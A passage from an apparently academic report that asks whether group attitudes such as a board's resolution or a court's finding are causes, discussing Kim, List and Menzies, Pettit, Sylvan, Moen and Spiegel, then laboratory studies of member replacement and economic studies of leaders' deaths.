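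Woodward's test has a drawback too, because irrelevant detail never disqualifies a cause. Suppose we describe the votes together with the colour of each director's tie. An intervention on this combination that changed enough votes would stop the sale, so the combination counts as a cause. Defenders of the test can say that citing the ties would be unhelpful. List and Menzies's test has the advantage of making it false that the combination caused the sale, provided that the closest alternatives include one where only a tie is different.

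The choice between the tests has only a limited effect on the case for group attitudes as causes. Even if Marras and Yli-Vakkuri are right, the board's resolution is still a cause of the sale, and Kim's argument against it still fails. A defender of group causes would only have to give up the claim that the exact votes were not a cause.

### Production

Kim could reject both tests because he thought real causes produce their effects. List and Menzies had complained that nobody had explained what production was, and Kim later said more about it. *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism* (Menzies 2015) reports that Kim required an unbroken chain of events in space and time between a productive cause and its effect. He also suggested that such chains consist of physical processes, such as a flow of energy or a transfer of momentum.

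Menzies replies with a dilemma. If production is by definition the transfer of a physical quantity such as energy, then Kim has ruled out mental causes distinct from physical events before the argument starts. If science has only discovered that production involves such a transfer, then production fails to separate causes from irrelevant events. When a man takes a contraceptive pill, an unbroken series of physiological processes leads from his body breaking it down to his not being pregnant, but the pill makes no difference to whether he becomes pregnant. Likewise, someone who casts a "dissolving spell" on an aspirin while dropping it into water starts a continuous process that ends with a dissolved aspirin, but the aspirin would have dissolved without the spell.

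Appealing to production does little to help an individualist about groups. When a director votes, energy passes through a raised hand or a telephone line, but it is hard to find a transfer of energy that belongs to the director's opinion that the price is fair rather than to the physical state of the director's brain. If lacking such a transfer disqualifies the firm's intention as a cause, it seems to disqualify the director's opinion as well. Production also fits badly with omissions. If a director who could have blocked the sale lets the deadline for objections pass, no energy flows from the director to the buyer, but the sale may depend on the director's failure to object.

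Kim's principle may imply that there are no causes at all. If realizers always take priority over what they realize, causation happens only at the most fundamental physical level, and some physicists think there may be no such level. Ned Block called this the problem of causal drainage.

Weslake suggests judging theories of causation by examples. He argues that we have good evidence that some events have higher-level causes, and that this evidence counts against any theory that forbids them. An individualist could object that the examples involving groups are in dispute. But an individualist who thinks that beliefs cause actions has already accepted higher-level causes in the case of persons, unless they identify each belief with its physical realizer.

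### The dilemma about closure, with a third horn

Downward exclusion raises a problem for the idea that the physical world is causally closed. Suppose an intention to move a hand causes the movement, and the neural state that realizes the intention does not. The movement is a physical event, but downward exclusion rules out its most plausible physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that this leaves Menzies with three bad options.

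- He can accept that some physical events have no physical cause. Kim warned that physics would then have to mention non-physical causes, perhaps even souls, to give a complete account of the world.
- He can weaken closure, so that it requires only a sufficient physical condition for every physical event. Bermúdez and Cahen then ask what explains the movement. If the intention explains it, physics cannot explain every physical event. If the neural state does, we have an explanation without the usual counterfactual, because the hand would have moved even without that neural state.
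- He can say that mental causes always depend on their particular realizers, so that both levels are causes in every case. But if the hand would not have moved under any nearby realizer of the intention, little remains of the idea that different neural states can do the same job.

Menzies, writing in the same issue of the journal, accepts that physical events sometimes lack a physical difference-making cause, but he denies that this threatens physicalism. He thinks the argument from closure is persuasive only because it uses "cause" in two senses. It is plausible that every physical event has a sufficient physical condition, but there could still be a distinct mental cause. Ruling that out would require every physical event to have a physical difference-maker, which in his view we have no good reason to believe. For example, when someone turns on a light by flipping a switch quickly, the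 quick flip is sufficient, but a slow one would have worked too. The difference-making cause is therefore the flip, whatever its speed, and no one would conclude from this that anything about the switch is non-physical.

I think Menzies has the stronger argument on the first option, because the neural state still suffices for the movement and no soul has to intervene. The second option is more awkward for him because he has to say that some physical events are best explained in terms from outside physics, which many physicalists would resist.

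Closure is much easier to give up in the case of groups. Physicalists value closure because physics has been very successful at explaining physical events without appealing to anything non-physical. The study of individuals has no similar record of explaining social events, and closure at the individual level was already doubtful because floods and power cuts also cause social events. List and Spiekermann say that once we treat causes as difference-makers, closure is contingent and holds for some systems but not others. Denying that every social event has an individual-level difference-maker means rejecting a form of individualism, which most people can do without changing their view of the physical world.

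### Attitudes defined by their effects

List defines attitudes by their function, which creates a different problem. Bermúdez and Cahen point out that if we define a state by what it causes, it is unclear how two of its realizers could differ in whether they cause those effects. Shapiro likewise takes a realizer to be whatever is sufficient for the causal relations that define the state. He agrees with List and Menzies that interventionism defeats Kim's argument, but he thinks realization-insensitivity is irrelevant to this, because the idea raises difficult questions about what counts as multiple realization.

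Suppose the firm's own officers ignore any board resolution that is not unanimous. On List's definition, an intention is a state that sets a target for action, and a vote that moves nobody in the firm sets no target. The firm therefore has no intention to sell unless the vote is unanimous, so we can't say that after a six-to-one vote it intends to sell but fails to act on its intention. This means the officers can never provide a case where the intention is present but doesn't affect what the firm does, and it becomes partly true by definition that the intention has its effect however it is realized. The cautious buyer is different because the obstacle is outside the firm, so the firm can intend to sell and fail.

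In *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, Beebee (2017) expects some version of the difference-making reply to deal with multiple realizability, but argues that a property defined by its typical effects still cannot cause those effects. Her best example is her cat, Fang, who is standing on the "k" key of her keyboard. She defines a "letter-maker" as anything in a state that typically makes letters appear on her screen and typically results from her presence at the computer. Fang is currently a letter-maker, and if he had not been one, no "k" would have appeared. But his paw on the key made the letter appear, and saying that his being a letter-maker also did so counts the same cause twice. Saying that the firm sold the division because it was in a state that leads to selling would be equally empty.

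A board's resolution can escape this objection. We can define it by the voting rule, as a vote in which at least four of the seven directors are in favour. The secretary can record it before anyone knows whether a sale will follow. Beebee also rejects some causes for being too disjunctive, such as "smiling or climbing Everest". The resolution covers 64 patterns of votes, but they share the obvious feature of having at least four votes in favour.

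The objection is stronger when we ascribe an attitude to a group solely from its behaviour. If our only evidence that a government wants to stay in power is that it behaves like a government that does, we cannot use that desire to explain the same behaviour. Beebee is not alarmed by her conclusion, since she thinks such properties can be useful in explanation and practice even if they cause nothing, but it is less welcome to anyone who wants group attitudes to be causes.

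### How common is downward exclusion?

In *The chances of higher-level causation*, Kertész (2019) accepts most of List and Menzies's framework but argues that it supports less autonomy than they claim. One of his arguments is that downward exclusion rests on the tacit assumption that a state is related to its realizers as a colour is to its shades, a model Menzies explicitly rejected. Without that assumption, Kertész argues, Menzies has no good argument against counting a realizer as a cause alongside the state it realizes.

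Shades of red lie next to one another, so a small change from crimson usually gives another red. The realizers of an intention need not be neighbours in this way. A small change to one of them might produce a state that realizes no intention at all, while the other realizers might be very different from it.

Voting patterns are a favourable case for List and Menzies, because the closest alternatives to a five-to-two majority are all other majorities. The dilemma profile is less favourable, since most of its closest alternatives lead to the opposite verdict. In the village charity, the goal of supporting fishermen's families rests on a founding deed and on trustees who follow it. An unwritten custom might have sustained the same goal, but replacing the deed with a custom would be more than a small change. If the closest alternative is a deed with one important clause missing, the goal may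 disappear.

Kertész also argues that a higher-level cause can depend on its particular realizer even when it is multiply realizable. Menzies had expected this mainly where the two are identical. The sale to the buyer who insisted on a unanimous vote is a counterexample, and Kertész concludes that causes at both levels are a serious possibility. He still thinks that exclusion from above may occur in real systems. List and Menzies also treat whether it occurs as an empirical question, so they disagree with him about what to expect before examining a particular system.

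### Pettit's dissent

Pettit, who developed the theory of group agency with List, does not accept List and Menzies's solution either. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), he argues that the model he worked out earlier with Frank Jackson deals with Kim's challenge more simply. On this model, a higher-level state programs for an effect if its presence more or less ensures that some lower-level state will bring about the effect. The board's resolution programs for the sale because, whichever directors make up the majority, the officers will find a buyer and sign the contract. The particular votes, phone calls and signatures implement it.

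Pettit counts both levels as causes and gives the lower levels some priority. This fits the model, since a state that programs for an effect relies on something else to implement it. He can therefore say that the resolution and the exact votes both caused the sale after the five-to-two vote, whereas List and Menzies say that only the resolution did. So even the leading defenders of group agents disagree about whether group causes exclude individual ones.

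Pettit and List need not disagree about what would have happened if the board had voted differently, so no experiment on the board could decide between them. Both also hold that the firm's intention helps explain the sale. But Pettit's version is open to an individualist reply. If the intention works only through what particular people do, a full enough account of those people, including how they would have responded to other votes and other colleagues, might explain why the sale would have gone ahead anyway.

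## Can facts about individuals explain the same stability?

So far, this report has compared group attitudes, as possible causes, with very detailed facts about individuals, such as the exact pattern of votes on a board, but an individualist can appeal to less detailed facts. In the example of the three-judge court, the judges vote separately on whether the defendant's negligence caused the injury (p) and whether the defendant had a duty of care (q). Their exact opinions are often too specific to be the cause of the damages, because slightly different opinions would have led to the same payment. But the individualist can instead cite the double majority, the less specific fact that at least two judges accept p and at least two accept q.

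As long as the court keeps the premise-based procedure, it finds liability in exactly those of the 64 profiles that have a double majority. If a judge retires, changes their mind or trades opinions with a colleague, either both the finding and the double majority remain or neither does. Evidence from such changes therefore can't favour the finding over the double majority as an explanation.

List and Menzies's test also gives the same result for the court's finding and the double majority. With the procedure fixed, the court never finds the defendant liable without a double majority, so the finding cannot exclude the double majority as a cause. Both are difference-making causes of the payment. The double majority is also multiply realizable, since many different sets of opinions produce it. Multiple realizability alone is therefore no reason to prefer a group-level cause.

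This rival account suggests that we could explain the payment and its stability without mentioning the court's finding, but it doesn't show that the finding has no effects.

### Changing the rule

A change of procedure can distinguish the double majority from the court's finding. Suppose the presiding judge tossed a coin to decide whether the court would vote on the premises or directly on liability, and the votes on the premises led to a finding of liability. In a dilemma profile, the double majority exists however the coin lands, but the defendant pays only if the court votes on the premises. If both results of the toss count as equally close, the defendant doesn't pay in some of the closest situations with a double majority, so the double majority fails the positive conditional. The finding satisfies it, because the defendant pays whenever the court finds them liable.

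This happens only in the six dilemma profiles. In the other ten profiles with a double majority, at least two judges accept both claims, so the defendant is liable under either procedure and the coin toss doesn't separate the two candidates. The argument also requires that the other procedure was a close possibility. If the court had voted on the premises in every case for two hundred years, it would be harder to justify treating a direct vote as a close possibility.

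Under a more drastic change, each candidate can occur without the other. If judge A becomes a spokesperson whose opinion settles the verdict, the court finds the defendant liable in the 16 profiles where A accepts both claims. Nine of these contain a double majority and seven do not. In another seven profiles, there is a double majority, but the court clears the defendant because A rejects at least one claim.

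### Adding the rule to the individual facts

The individualist can reply that a voting rule is just something people accept and follow. The rival cause would then be that at least two judges accept p, at least two accept q, and the judges and officials treat separate votes on p and q as settling the verdict. This no longer holds when the court switches to a direct vote. To cover those findings, the individualist can add the alternative that at least two judges accept both claims and everyone treats the direct vote as settling the verdict. Further alternatives would cover spokespersons, supermajorities and any other procedure.

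Once the list of individual facts is complete, it holds in exactly the same situations as the court's finding, so no change of members, opinions or procedure can produce one without the other. If the list and the finding are the same property under two descriptions, the finding is a cause whenever the listed facts are. If they are different properties, they still pass or fail both conditionals together, so the test gives no reason to reject the finding as a cause while accepting the list. The individualist has shown at most that we don't need to mention the court's finding. The explanation is now a long list whose items share little except that each amounts to such a finding.

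Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, reaches a similar problem by asking why members go along with a group's decisions. Roth distinguishes two arguments that group minds are indispensable. The first is that the best theory of some social phenomenon refers to them. Roth thinks this argument is fairly weak, because explanations in terms of individuals compete with such a theory and no social theory is as well established as the best theories in physics. The second argument is practical. Someone who shares a political party's goals can see that the party must keep its judgments consistent, or voters will ridicule it.

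Roth argues that the discursive dilemma fits badly with the practical argument. Three colleagues at Chicago airport all oppose taking the train into the city, but their majority views on its safety, speed and scenery commit them to taking it, much as the three employees' votes committed their company to a sacrifice none of them supported. A colleague who boards against their own judgment seems irrational, and the practical argument was supposed to show what a rational member would do. Boarding would be rational if each colleague intended to abide by the group's decisions. But then the members' own intentions would help explain what the group does, and there would be less reason to think that the group has a mind of its own.

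This is a good objection to the claim that group minds are indispensable. Roth also remarks that if the members' actions fully explained the group's rationality, the group as a subject would be "epiphenomenal at best", meaning it would have no effects. That doesn't follow if causes are difference-makers. If the colleagues would have taken a taxi had the group decided against the train, the decision made a difference. It had this influence because they intended to abide by it, but we can't tell from that intention alone whether they will take the train or a taxi.

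### Do group beliefs consist in what members accept?

Kurt Sylvan offers the individualist a simpler fact than the long list. In *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), he grants that group agents exist but denies that List and Pettit have shown facts about them to be hard to reduce to facts about individuals. List and Pettit rely on the observations that a group must often believe what few of its members personally believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often depend on the members' attitudes to other propositions.

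Sylvan thinks the inference from these observations is invalid because the second is ambiguous and, on the only reading that makes it true, irrelevant to reducibility. The distinction seems to be between what leads a group to form a belief and what the belief consists in. For example, a court may find a defendant liable because of votes on p and q, but that doesn't settle what its finding consists in after the votes are over.

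The first observation doesn't establish irreducibility either, because a group's belief might consist in its members holding an attitude weaker than personal belief toward the same proposition. Suppose judge B privately thinks the defendant is not liable but accepts the finding for the purposes of the court's work. B signs the judgment and relies on it in the next related case. If the other judges do the same, the court's finding could consist in all the judges accepting that the defendant is liable. This would explain how a court can find something that most of its members don't believe. Theories of this kind are popular in work on joint belief, and Sylvan complains that List and Pettit never discuss them.

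The judges' acceptance is a better rival to the court's finding than the double majority is, because it can change with the finding when the procedure changes. In a dilemma profile, the judges accept that the defendant is liable if they vote on the premises, and that the defendant is not liable if they vote directly on liability.

List and Pettit replied in the same issue of the journal. In Kang's summary, they say that a group can produce its beliefs in many ways, and that members are supposed to accept a belief after the group has produced it, not before. On this view, even if a group can't have a belief unless its members accept it, the belief can't readily be reduced to a pattern of acceptance.

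The reply is persuasive about how a belief forms, but Sylvan can question whether the group has the belief before its members accept it. Suppose the clerk has counted the votes and worked out that the defendant is liable, but has not told the judges. List and Pettit could say the court has already reached its finding, since the procedure is complete, while Sylvan could say the court has no belief until the judges accept the result. List's functional definition of belief gives Sylvan some support, because a result nobody has accepted is not yet guiding the court.

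Either way, the court's finding can be a cause. If it consists in the judges' acceptance, it has the same effects as that acceptance. Sylvan is a realist about group agents, and "redundant" in Sylvan's title means that facts about them add little to what we could say about individuals.

### Members who vote strategically

The coin toss separated the court's finding from the double majority because we assumed that the judges would vote as they believed under either procedure. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues that we shouldn't expect members to be so sincere. In one of Moen's examples, a committee of three is deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure. They agree that the candidate should get it if and only if the candidate is good at both research and teaching. A thinks the candidate is good at both, B thinks the candidate is good only at research, and C thinks the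 candidate is good only at teaching.

If the committee votes sincerely on research and teaching, both pass by two to one and the candidate gets tenure, although B and C oppose it. But if B and C care only about the final decision and know how the others are likely to vote, each can vote against the claim they believe.

| | Good researcher: belief | Good researcher: vote | Good teacher: belief | Good teacher: vote |
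|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no | no |
| C | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no |

The committee now refuses tenure. Either B or C could have achieved this alone, since the candidate must pass on both counts. If the committee voted directly on tenure, B and C could vote honestly and get the same result. Changing the procedure therefore makes no difference when members care only about the outcome.

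This brings back a simple rival explanation at the individual level. If all the members vote this way, the committee refuses tenure in the six dilemma profiles and grants it in the same ten profiles under both procedures. Its decision then matches whether at least two members want the candidate to have tenure, through every change of members, opinions or procedure.

Moen also claims, less convincingly, that the procedure makes no difference if the members care about the premises and not about the outcome. On this account, B and C would vote for tenure in a direct vote so that the committee would accept both premises, as it would under the premise-based procedure. But B thinks the candidate is a good researcher and a poor teacher, and a committee could hold that view while refusing tenure. B gains by voting for tenure only if the committee would otherwise conclude that the candidate is a good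 teacher and a poor researcher, but then C already agrees with the committee on both premises and has no reason to vote strategically. If the committee would otherwise reject both premises, neither B nor C clearly gains by switching. The members' incentives therefore still depend on how the committee adjusts its judgments about the premises, which is part of its procedure.

Strategic voting can also lead a group to reject something that all its members believe. Moen describes a party that will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions only if it accepts three claims: emissions cause global warming, cutting them won't harm the economy, and cutting them won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three members believe the first claim. B doubts the second and C doubts the third, so both oppose the cuts, but a sincere vote would pass all three claims. B and C don't know how the others will vote, so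 they vote against every claim to be safe, and the party officially denies that emissions cause warming. Moen argues that we can't understand this mistake by treating the party as an agent that responds to evidence, because the evidence was clear and every member accepted it.

No voting rule entirely prevents this sort of behaviour. Moen cites a theorem of Franz Dietrich and List about connected propositions. If a rule always gives complete and consistent group judgments and meets certain other standard conditions, then either one person dictates the result or, for some combination of members' judgments, a member can change the result by voting insincerely. But the theorem doesn't establish how often members will want to do so. List and Pettit suggest encouraging a culture in which people approve of honest voting. Moen doubts that this will work, because members would have to know one another's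 real opinions, and a majority that benefits from strategic voting is unlikely to disapprove of it. However, Moen accepts that if members did vote honestly, the procedure would determine the group's attitudes and we would need to treat the group as an agent. So how strong the objection is depends on how people in real committees vote.

Moen concludes that we should eliminate group agency from our explanations, which would leave no group attitudes to be causes. But the argument is about how a group reaches its judgments, and even a judgment that members have manipulated can have effects. If the university follows the committee's decision, the refusal makes a difference to the candidate's career. The party's denial might stop its spokespeople from mentioning global warming, even though all its members believe in it.

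### The pivotal member

Strategic voting works for B because B's vote can change the result. If the committee votes sincerely on research and teaching, B's vote for the candidate's research is pivotal, because the candidate would not get tenure without it. B's vote and the committee's decision are therefore both difference-making causes of the candidate getting tenure, provided the innermost sphere contains only situations with the actual votes.

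We can compare the committee's decision with B's vote by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If B had voted against the candidate's research but C had voted for it, the committee would still have awarded tenure and the candidate would still have got it. If B had voted for the research but C had voted against the teaching, the committee would have refused and the candidate would not have got tenure. In both cases, the candidate's outcome follows the committee's decision rather than B's vote. B's vote makes a difference because it helps to determine that decision.

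Members of small groups are often pivotal, meaning that they could change the result by voting differently. In a group of three, the other two members can have 16 combinations of opinions. The third member is pivotal in eight of these under the premise-based procedure and in six under a direct vote. The premise-based procedure therefore gives each member more opportunities to change the result, even though it can overrule the majority on the conclusion.

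The same person may also be pivotal every time. Suppose that on a court of nine, four judges always take one side, four always take the other, and the ninth decides. Replacing any of the eight with someone who has the same views changes nothing, but a new ninth judge could reverse every decision. The best explanation of why this court decides as it does would mention the ninth judge. This is a reason to doubt that the court would have reached the same decisions with different members, but its decisions still have effects, since defendants go to prison because the court has convicted them.

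A member can also be pivotal in carrying out a decision. Suppose a group decides to do something and needs one member, Andre, to do it. Pettit says it is up to individuals whether to act for the group. Roth objects that if it is up to Andre, the group has not settled what it will do, and an intention is supposed to settle that.

One possible answer is that members are replaceable, so if Andre refuses, somebody else will act. Roth gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Sometimes only one person can do the task, and Pettit wants groups to have intentions in those cases too. And where there are substitutes, someone has to find and instruct them on the group's behalf, which raises the original problem again. Roth suggests instead that members can act directly on a group's intention and treat the matter as settled, just as someone who decided on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday normally goes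 without deciding again.

If only Andre can carry out the group's decision, its effect may depend heavily on what he is like, and so be less stable, even if the vote was unanimous. But his refusal would show only that the group's intention needs his cooperation to have its effect. If he does act, and would not have acted without the group's decision, the decision is still a cause of what he does.

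### Do group agents exist at all?

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, rejects group causes more directly, holding that only individuals act or intervene. Spiegel draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved, in which early humans who hunted an antelope together each knew the common goal, their own role and their partner's. On Spiegel's reading, "we" is shorthand for individuals who have synchronized their intentions in this way, and the same is true of talk about what a country or a company wants.

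Spiegel replies to three arguments in List and Pettit's *Group Agency*. The first is that treating a group as an agent gives a simpler explanation of what it does. Spiegel considers this simplicity merely practical and compares it to thermodynamics, whose laws are simpler than those of statistical mechanics but reduce to them. The comparison is good, but it supports only the claim that group agents are dispensable. We can explain boiling in terms of molecules and still say that boiling water broke a sealed flask. To show that a group's intention caused nothing, Spiegel would need a further argument, such as Kim's exclusion argument.

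Spiegel's second reply is that supervenience is at most a logical relation and explains nothing causally. An aggregation rule is just a mapping from individual inputs to a collective output, and if it produces inconsistent results, the members can change its conditions until most of them will accept it. Spiegel is right that supervenience alone doesn't make a group attitude a cause. But List and Menzies base their case for higher-level causes on what would have happened in other situations, and Spiegel doesn't discuss that argument. Two different mappings can also give different outputs from the same inputs, as the court's two procedures do. Spiegel can account for this by adding that the members agree, at least implicitly, to the output. That is close to Sylvan's view, on which group beliefs can still be causes.

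List and Pettit also argue that we need group agents to assign responsibility. Spiegel objects that individuals always bear the cost of penalties like the one of about five billion dollars that the US consumer-protection authority imposed on Facebook for violating its users' privacy. These individuals may have known nothing about the violations, as when an employee loses their job because profits fall. This is a serious objection to punishing companies, but who should pay for a harm is a separate question from whether a company's policy helped cause it.

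List and Pettit don't claim that groups have powers independent of people either. Briggs (2012) explains in *The normative standing of group agents* that they treat group attitudes as irreducible but accept a form of methodological individualism that rules out forces above the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. They therefore disagree with Spiegel about whether a complete account of the individuals would leave anything for the group's attitudes to explain.

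Spiegel sees no reason in principle why AI-assisted research could not describe more and more of what groups do in terms of individuals, even if the descriptions become very complicated. To explain why a firm's intention would survive a change of directors, such a description would have to include the present directors, the people who might replace them, and how newcomers come to follow the firm's existing decisions and procedures.

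## What happens in human groups when members are replaced?

To study how newcomers take up a group's existing practices, psychologists have replaced the members of small groups one at a time. In 1961, R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Most of the group were confederates who publicly reported much more movement than people normally see, and the naive participants went along with them. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates one by one with naive participants, and later those participants with others.

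The estimates gradually fell to normal levels. But *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, by Baum, Richerson and colleagues, describes how the exaggeration lasted for several more rounds of replacement, or "generations", after the last confederate had left. Some participants were therefore following a tradition without having met anyone who started it.

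The newcomers must have learned to exaggerate from the members they joined, since people who haven't joined such a group report less movement. But they learned a norm, which is hard to call an attitude of the group as an agent, because each participant gave a separate estimate and the group never had to decide or do anything together.

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition, because each newcomer drifts a little towards what they would naturally say. They inferred that any belief that persists must have some value of its own. Whether this inference holds depends on how much newcomers drift.

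### How quickly a tradition fades

Suppose every member of a group starts out exaggerating by the same amount, and in each generation a newcomer replaces the longest-serving member. Each newcomer's estimate is 80 per cent of the way from the normal estimate to the average estimate of the members already present, and it never changes afterwards. The table shows the share of the original exaggeration that remains in the group's average estimate.

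| Complete turnovers of the group | Group of two | Group of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 70% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 29% | 30% |

A group of four needs twice as many replacements as a pair to turn over completely. Its tradition therefore lasts for more generations, but both groups lose about the same amount of their tradition with each complete turnover.

In the group of four, the first replacement lowers the average exaggeration by only 5 per cent, so someone who tested the tradition by replacing one member would hardly notice a change, although the tradition will eventually disappear. List and Menzies's test, which covers only the closest alternatives, could miss this slow decline.

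If newcomers instead went 99 per cent of the way, the group would lose only about 2 per cent of the exaggeration with each turnover, and the tradition would outlast any experiment. An arbitrary practice can therefore last a long time without having any value of its own.

How much newcomers keep also depends on what they are asked to learn. In 1971, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan gave laboratory groups strategies for solving a task and then replaced the members. One effective strategy passed unchanged through multiple generations, but groups rapidly abandoned a more complicated alternative. A strategy is closer to a group attitude than an estimate of how far a light moved is, because the strategy guided what the group did. But newcomers might have found a simple strategy for themselves, so its survival is weaker evidence of learning than the survival of an exaggerated estimate.

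### Choosing between red and blue anagrams

Baum and colleagues wanted to see traditions form without confederates. They recruited 278 students at the University of California, Davis, and put them in groups of four to solve anagrams for money. Before each anagram, the group had to agree on a red card or a blue one. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a time-out in which nobody could earn anything. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the person who had been there longest.

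The time-out lasted one, two or three minutes, depending on the session, and there were six sessions of each kind. Anagrams took about a minute to solve on average, so we can estimate what each member would earn by always choosing the same colour for 12 minutes.

| Time-out after a blue anagram | Always red | Always blue | What the groups chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | A weak preference for blue, with many changes |
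| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | Mostly red, with large shifts towards blue in two sessions |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | A strong preference for red in all six sessions by the fourth generation |

The sessions ran for 10 to 15 generations, so each group replaced all its members at least twice. Baum and colleagues measured the strength of a tradition by how many members had never seen their group choose the other colour, ignoring a single exception. On average, traditions grew stronger for about five generations and then stayed about as strong. Unlike the exaggerated estimates, they did not fade, probably because the better colour kept paying more.

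The payoffs could therefore explain both the choice and its persistence, just as an outside cause kept the swimming club's children in caps. But two groups in the pilot experiments chose only blue, even though a two-minute time-out after blue made red the better choice. When the experimenter eventually forced them to choose red some of the time, the participants usually failed to notice that no time-out followed, and they went straight back to blue. The payoffs cannot explain why these groups stuck to blue, although blue's larger immediate reward may have helped.

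Observers at the table counted every remark meant to influence the choice. They found that existing members began instructing newcomers almost at once and continued at a steady rate throughout the session. Most of the instructions were accurate, but about 10 per cent were false when the time-out lasted two or three minutes, compared with 4 per cent when it lasted one. Members sometimes exaggerated the length of the time-out, claiming, for example, that it lasted five minutes.

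A group could therefore keep choosing red while its members' reasons changed, which is a modest example of multiple realizability. One member might have worked out the earnings and another might have believed a false story about the time-outs, but the group would still ask for a red card.

The decision rule probably contributed to this stability. Because the group needed everyone's agreement, one unconvinced newcomer could hold up the earnings of the other three. Baum and colleagues suggest that experienced members would have had less reason to teach newcomers if each person had chosen and solved anagrams alone. A unanimity rule lets any judge block a finding of liability, but in the anagram groups it also gave members a reason to persuade newcomers. Counting voting patterns misses this effect because it treats the newcomer's opinion as fixed.

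Practices that did not need everyone's agreement were less likely to survive. In several groups, someone began trying out letter combinations with pencil and paper. Others usually copied this for some generations, but it seldom helped them solve anagrams faster, and it always died out.

In an earlier experiment, which Baum and colleagues also describe, Chester Insko and colleagues set up three "villages" of four people who made and traded origami. One village had more power than the others. About every 20 minutes, a newcomer replaced one person in each village. Production increased over the generations, and members kept giving instructions about matters such as production, strikes and relations with the other villages. These groups did more together than choose a colour, but because the villages also influenced one another, it is harder to say what sustained a particular village's practices.

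### Improvement can hide a change of method

If a group performs well after its members change, it may have kept its old way of working or found a better one. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses*, set out to show that people can pass improvements on a task down through a series of replacements. If later members did better than the founders by changing what the founders did, that would support the study's aim, but it would also be evidence that the group's original plan had not survived.

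In a tower-building task, scores rose steadily over the generations when experimenters measured each tower as soon as people finished it. In another condition, the experimenters waited five minutes and tried to test the tower's stability before measuring it. Builders then found it harder to judge whether a new design would score well, and they relied more on the designs they had inherited. This made it easier to tell which chain of builders a tower came from, but there was only very weak evidence that scores improved.

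The way newcomers join also matters. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* contrasts two common designs. In a linear transmission chain, each person learns from one predecessor, and the two never work together. In a replacement group, newcomers usually learn from several people at once and can influence them in return. Most boards and committees are more like replacement groups. If one director misremembers a policy, another can correct the mistake before it reaches the newcomer. In a chain, the same mistake may pass to everyone who follows.

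A message can change as people pass it on, even if it seems to survive. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed short texts about imaginary creatures through four generations. One text explained that purple berries were poisonous to yellow creatures. The original texts only described dangers, but new norms emerged in the first study's 368 completed chains. A community that has turned a warning into a prohibition may behave just as it did before, but if someone discovered an antidote, the prohibition could still keep people from eating the berries after the warning no longer applied.

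### When national leaders die

Researchers cannot replace heads of government by experiment, but some leaders die in office of natural causes or in accidents, at times that have little to do with the state of the economy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

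For each death, they squared the change in growth and divided it by the squared change they would expect from the country's usual ups and downs. If leaders made no difference, the average of these ratios should be about 1.

| | Deaths | Average ratio | Probability of a ratio at least this high if leaders made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 57 | 1.31 | 0.057 |
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.62 | 0.019 |
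| Democracies | 22 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

A second test, which required fewer assumptions about how growth behaves, gave stronger evidence for all countries together (p = 0.017). Growth was as likely to rise as to fall after a death, so the average change was close to zero, but the changes were larger than usual. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, or 2.1 points in an autocracy.

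The result also depended on how the autocracy was organised. Growth changed markedly after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but not detectably after the deaths of 15 whose countries had parties. Autocracies with and without a legislature differed in a similar way. Leaders mattered most where they faced the fewest checks, as in the court whose verdict follows one spokesperson.

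The contrast with democracies is less certain than it may look in the table. There were only 22 deaths in democracies, and if we treat the two ratios as independent estimates of variance, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Jones and Olken also point out that their method cannot detect the influence of leaders whose successors closely resemble them. A party that always chooses similar leaders could therefore produce stable growth even if each leader had a lot of influence.

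Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because growth can vary across leaders more than chance would predict even when we can't say which leaders made the difference. But it is a reason to be careful with striking examples such as China, where growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards, and Mozambique, where it went from −7.7 per cent under Samora Machel to 2.4 per cent after his death.

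These examples also show why we may learn little about group attitudes even from a leader's unplanned death. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power two years after Mao died, moved China towards a market economy, and Machel's successor introduced free-market policies and made peace with the insurgents. Both governments' goals changed with their leaders. Growth in Mozambique might have stayed negative under another leader equally committed to Machel's policies, but we cannot learn from Machel's death whether it would have.

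Growth depends on many things besides what a government intends, so it can stay the same when the government's goals change. Inflation depends more directly on policy, and Jones and Olken found unusual changes in inflation after the deaths of autocrats but not of democrats. They found no unusual change in armed conflict, although wars are rare enough that they could have missed such a change.

### Managers who change firms

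With firms, researchers can also test whether a practice follows a person to a new organisation. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked about 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years in each of two or more firms, using a sample of about 600 American firms from 1969 to 1999. They first accounted for lasting differences between firms, for the year, and for changes in things like a firm's size and earnings. They then measured how much more of the variation in firms' practices they could explain by knowing who the managers were.

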